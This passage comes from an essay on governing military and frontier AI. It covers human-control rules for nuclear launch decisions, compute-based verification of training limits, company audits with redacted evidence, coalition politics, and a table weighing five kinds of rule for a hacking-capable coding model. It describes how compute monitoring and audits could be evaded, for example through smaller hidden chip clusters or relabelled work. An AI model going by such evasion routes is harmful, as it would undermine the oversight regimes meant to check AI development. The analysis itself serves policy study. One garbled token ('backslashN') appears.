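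### Keeping a person in a given role

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, the same directional charge is illegal if a tripwire sets it off and legal if a soldier has to fire it. Because the rule depends on whether a soldier fires the charge, improvements to the charge cannot make the rule obsolete.

The United States and China have accepted a rule of this kind for nuclear weapons, at least in words. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as we know, neither side had to give up anything, because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The statement is not a treaty, and it has no definitions or means of checking compliance. It still has some value, because a government that later automated the decision would be breaking a public promise and not just changing a private policy.

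It is harder to settle how much of the work before the decision a machine may do. Warning software might report 200 incoming missiles with 98% confidence, give the president eight minutes to decide, and recommend one of three responses. The president would formally make the decision, but everything he knew about the attack would come from the software. An American policy framework published a month before the Lima meeting went further than the joint statement by also forbidding agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to informing the president's decision.

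A better rule would specify what the person must be able to do. It could require a second source of information that does not pass through the same software, enough time to consult it, and the power to refuse without having to justify the refusal on the spot. Writing the second source into a manual is fairly easy, but allowing time to consult it is difficult for nuclear weapons. Missiles may arrive before anyone has checked much, and governments that fear losing their weapons in a first strike will not want to wait.

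### Checking limits on chips and training

Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways to check whether states are complying with a limit on military AI. States could allow intrusive inspections, restrict physical features such as a drone's size, regulate behaviour that others can observe, or restrict computing hardware. Restricting hardware has attracted the most interest because software is easy to copy and hide, whereas training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

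In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for checking compliance with limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training process. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and check that the saved copies matched the record. They would also track sales of chips, so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. The system would need suitable chips, honest manufacturers and access to data centres, including military ones.

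Monitoring compute also works best when training runs are enormous. A leading chip of 2023 performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take some 32,000 chips three months. In the same time, about 3,200 chips can perform 10^25 operations, and they are much easier to hide. This is why backslashN thinks Anthropic's statement is bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them.

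Another approach is to monitor how known companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log the chip time and purpose of every job it runs. Auditors would then check the share of chip time spent on making AI more capable. In their example, an agreed slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. They concede that the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, though nobody has tried this against a real company with billions of dollars at stake.

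Auditors would need to know which work the limit covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include too much than too little, because companies will relabel work to avoid the limit. They still exclude some safety research and product development, partly so that companies can put the computing power freed by the limit to good use. Including everything an AI company does would be simpler. They accept that no definition will perfectly sort projects that might be both safety research and product improvements, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably.

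Outside checks have begun, but AI companies set the terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep other developers from learning things that could speed up their work.

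That is a respectable reason, and METR was at least free to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. But armies refuse inspectors because of the same trade-off, and it would be worse between the United States and China, where the inspectors would work for the rival. These company audits also don't cover secret government data centres.

### Who could form a coalition

A few companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, so only a few parties would have to accept a limit. However, those parties are each other's main rivals. Norway and Austria could give up their land mines without US agreement, but they have no leading AI models of their own.

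Such countries can still control what companies sell to their citizens, and the EU's market is large enough for its rules to influence products designed elsewhere. But a rule about products does not stop a company in California from training a model and using it only internally. A few smaller powers have more influence over hardware. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Both could in theory make sales conditional on inspections, but they depend on the United States for their security and are unlikely to do so against its wishes.

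AI companies might be better partners than arms manufacturers were. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions calls for a pause from industry and government, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the UN to act when the bill appeared. An executive can sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to stop before competitors do. Governments could remove that excuse with a binding rule, but American companies would then ask about competitors in China.

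Whether a ban without the two leading states would carry stigma depends mostly on how visible the harm is. A company that makes fake nudes of real women can lose customers and advertisers even in countries without such a ban, because people can see who was harmed and who is responsible. Training a powerful model has no visible victim and happens in private. A treaty against it, signed by a hundred countries that would not have trained one anyway, would probably embarrass nobody at first. It might matter a great deal after a serious accident, since campaigners would already have a rule to cite.

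### One capability under five rules

The table shows how each kind of rule might apply to a hypothetical general coding model that can find a flaw in a company's network, write a program to exploit it and break in without help. Security teams use the model to test their own networks, and criminals would like to use it to attack other people's.

| What the rule attaches to | Possible wording | Likely failure |
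|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Nobody may sell AI intended for illegal break-ins | The maker intends the model for programming |
| Effect | Nobody may release a model that breaks into more than 20 of 100 test networks, unless it has adequate safeguards | The score depends on the test and its budget, and safeguards may hinder defenders |
| Particular use | Nobody may use AI to enter a network without its owner's permission | Most countries already forbid this, and attackers are hard to identify |
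| Technical threshold | Developers need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations | A smaller, more efficient model escapes, while a large model with no talent for hacking needs a licence |
| Human role | A person must approve every attempt to break in | Someone may approve a thousand attempts a day without reading them, and criminals will ignore the rule |

A combination of rules would work better than any single one. A compute threshold could determine which models developers have to test, and regulators could add smaller models that perform suspiciously well. If a model failed the test, its developer would have to restrict the model's hacking abilities to security teams that had shown which networks they are responsible for. Those teams would need a person's approval before using them on a live system, which is realistic for a hospital's own staff because they have few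 systems and good reason not to break them.

This would not restrain a government's own hackers. Intelligence agencies want to break into foreign networks and would resist a ban for the same reasons air forces kept their drones. A rule about targets has better prospects, because states could agree never to use AI to attack hospitals or the safety systems of nuclear power stations and still keep their hacking tools. They would have to accept that, when a hospital's computers fail, investigators may need months to find out who was responsible.
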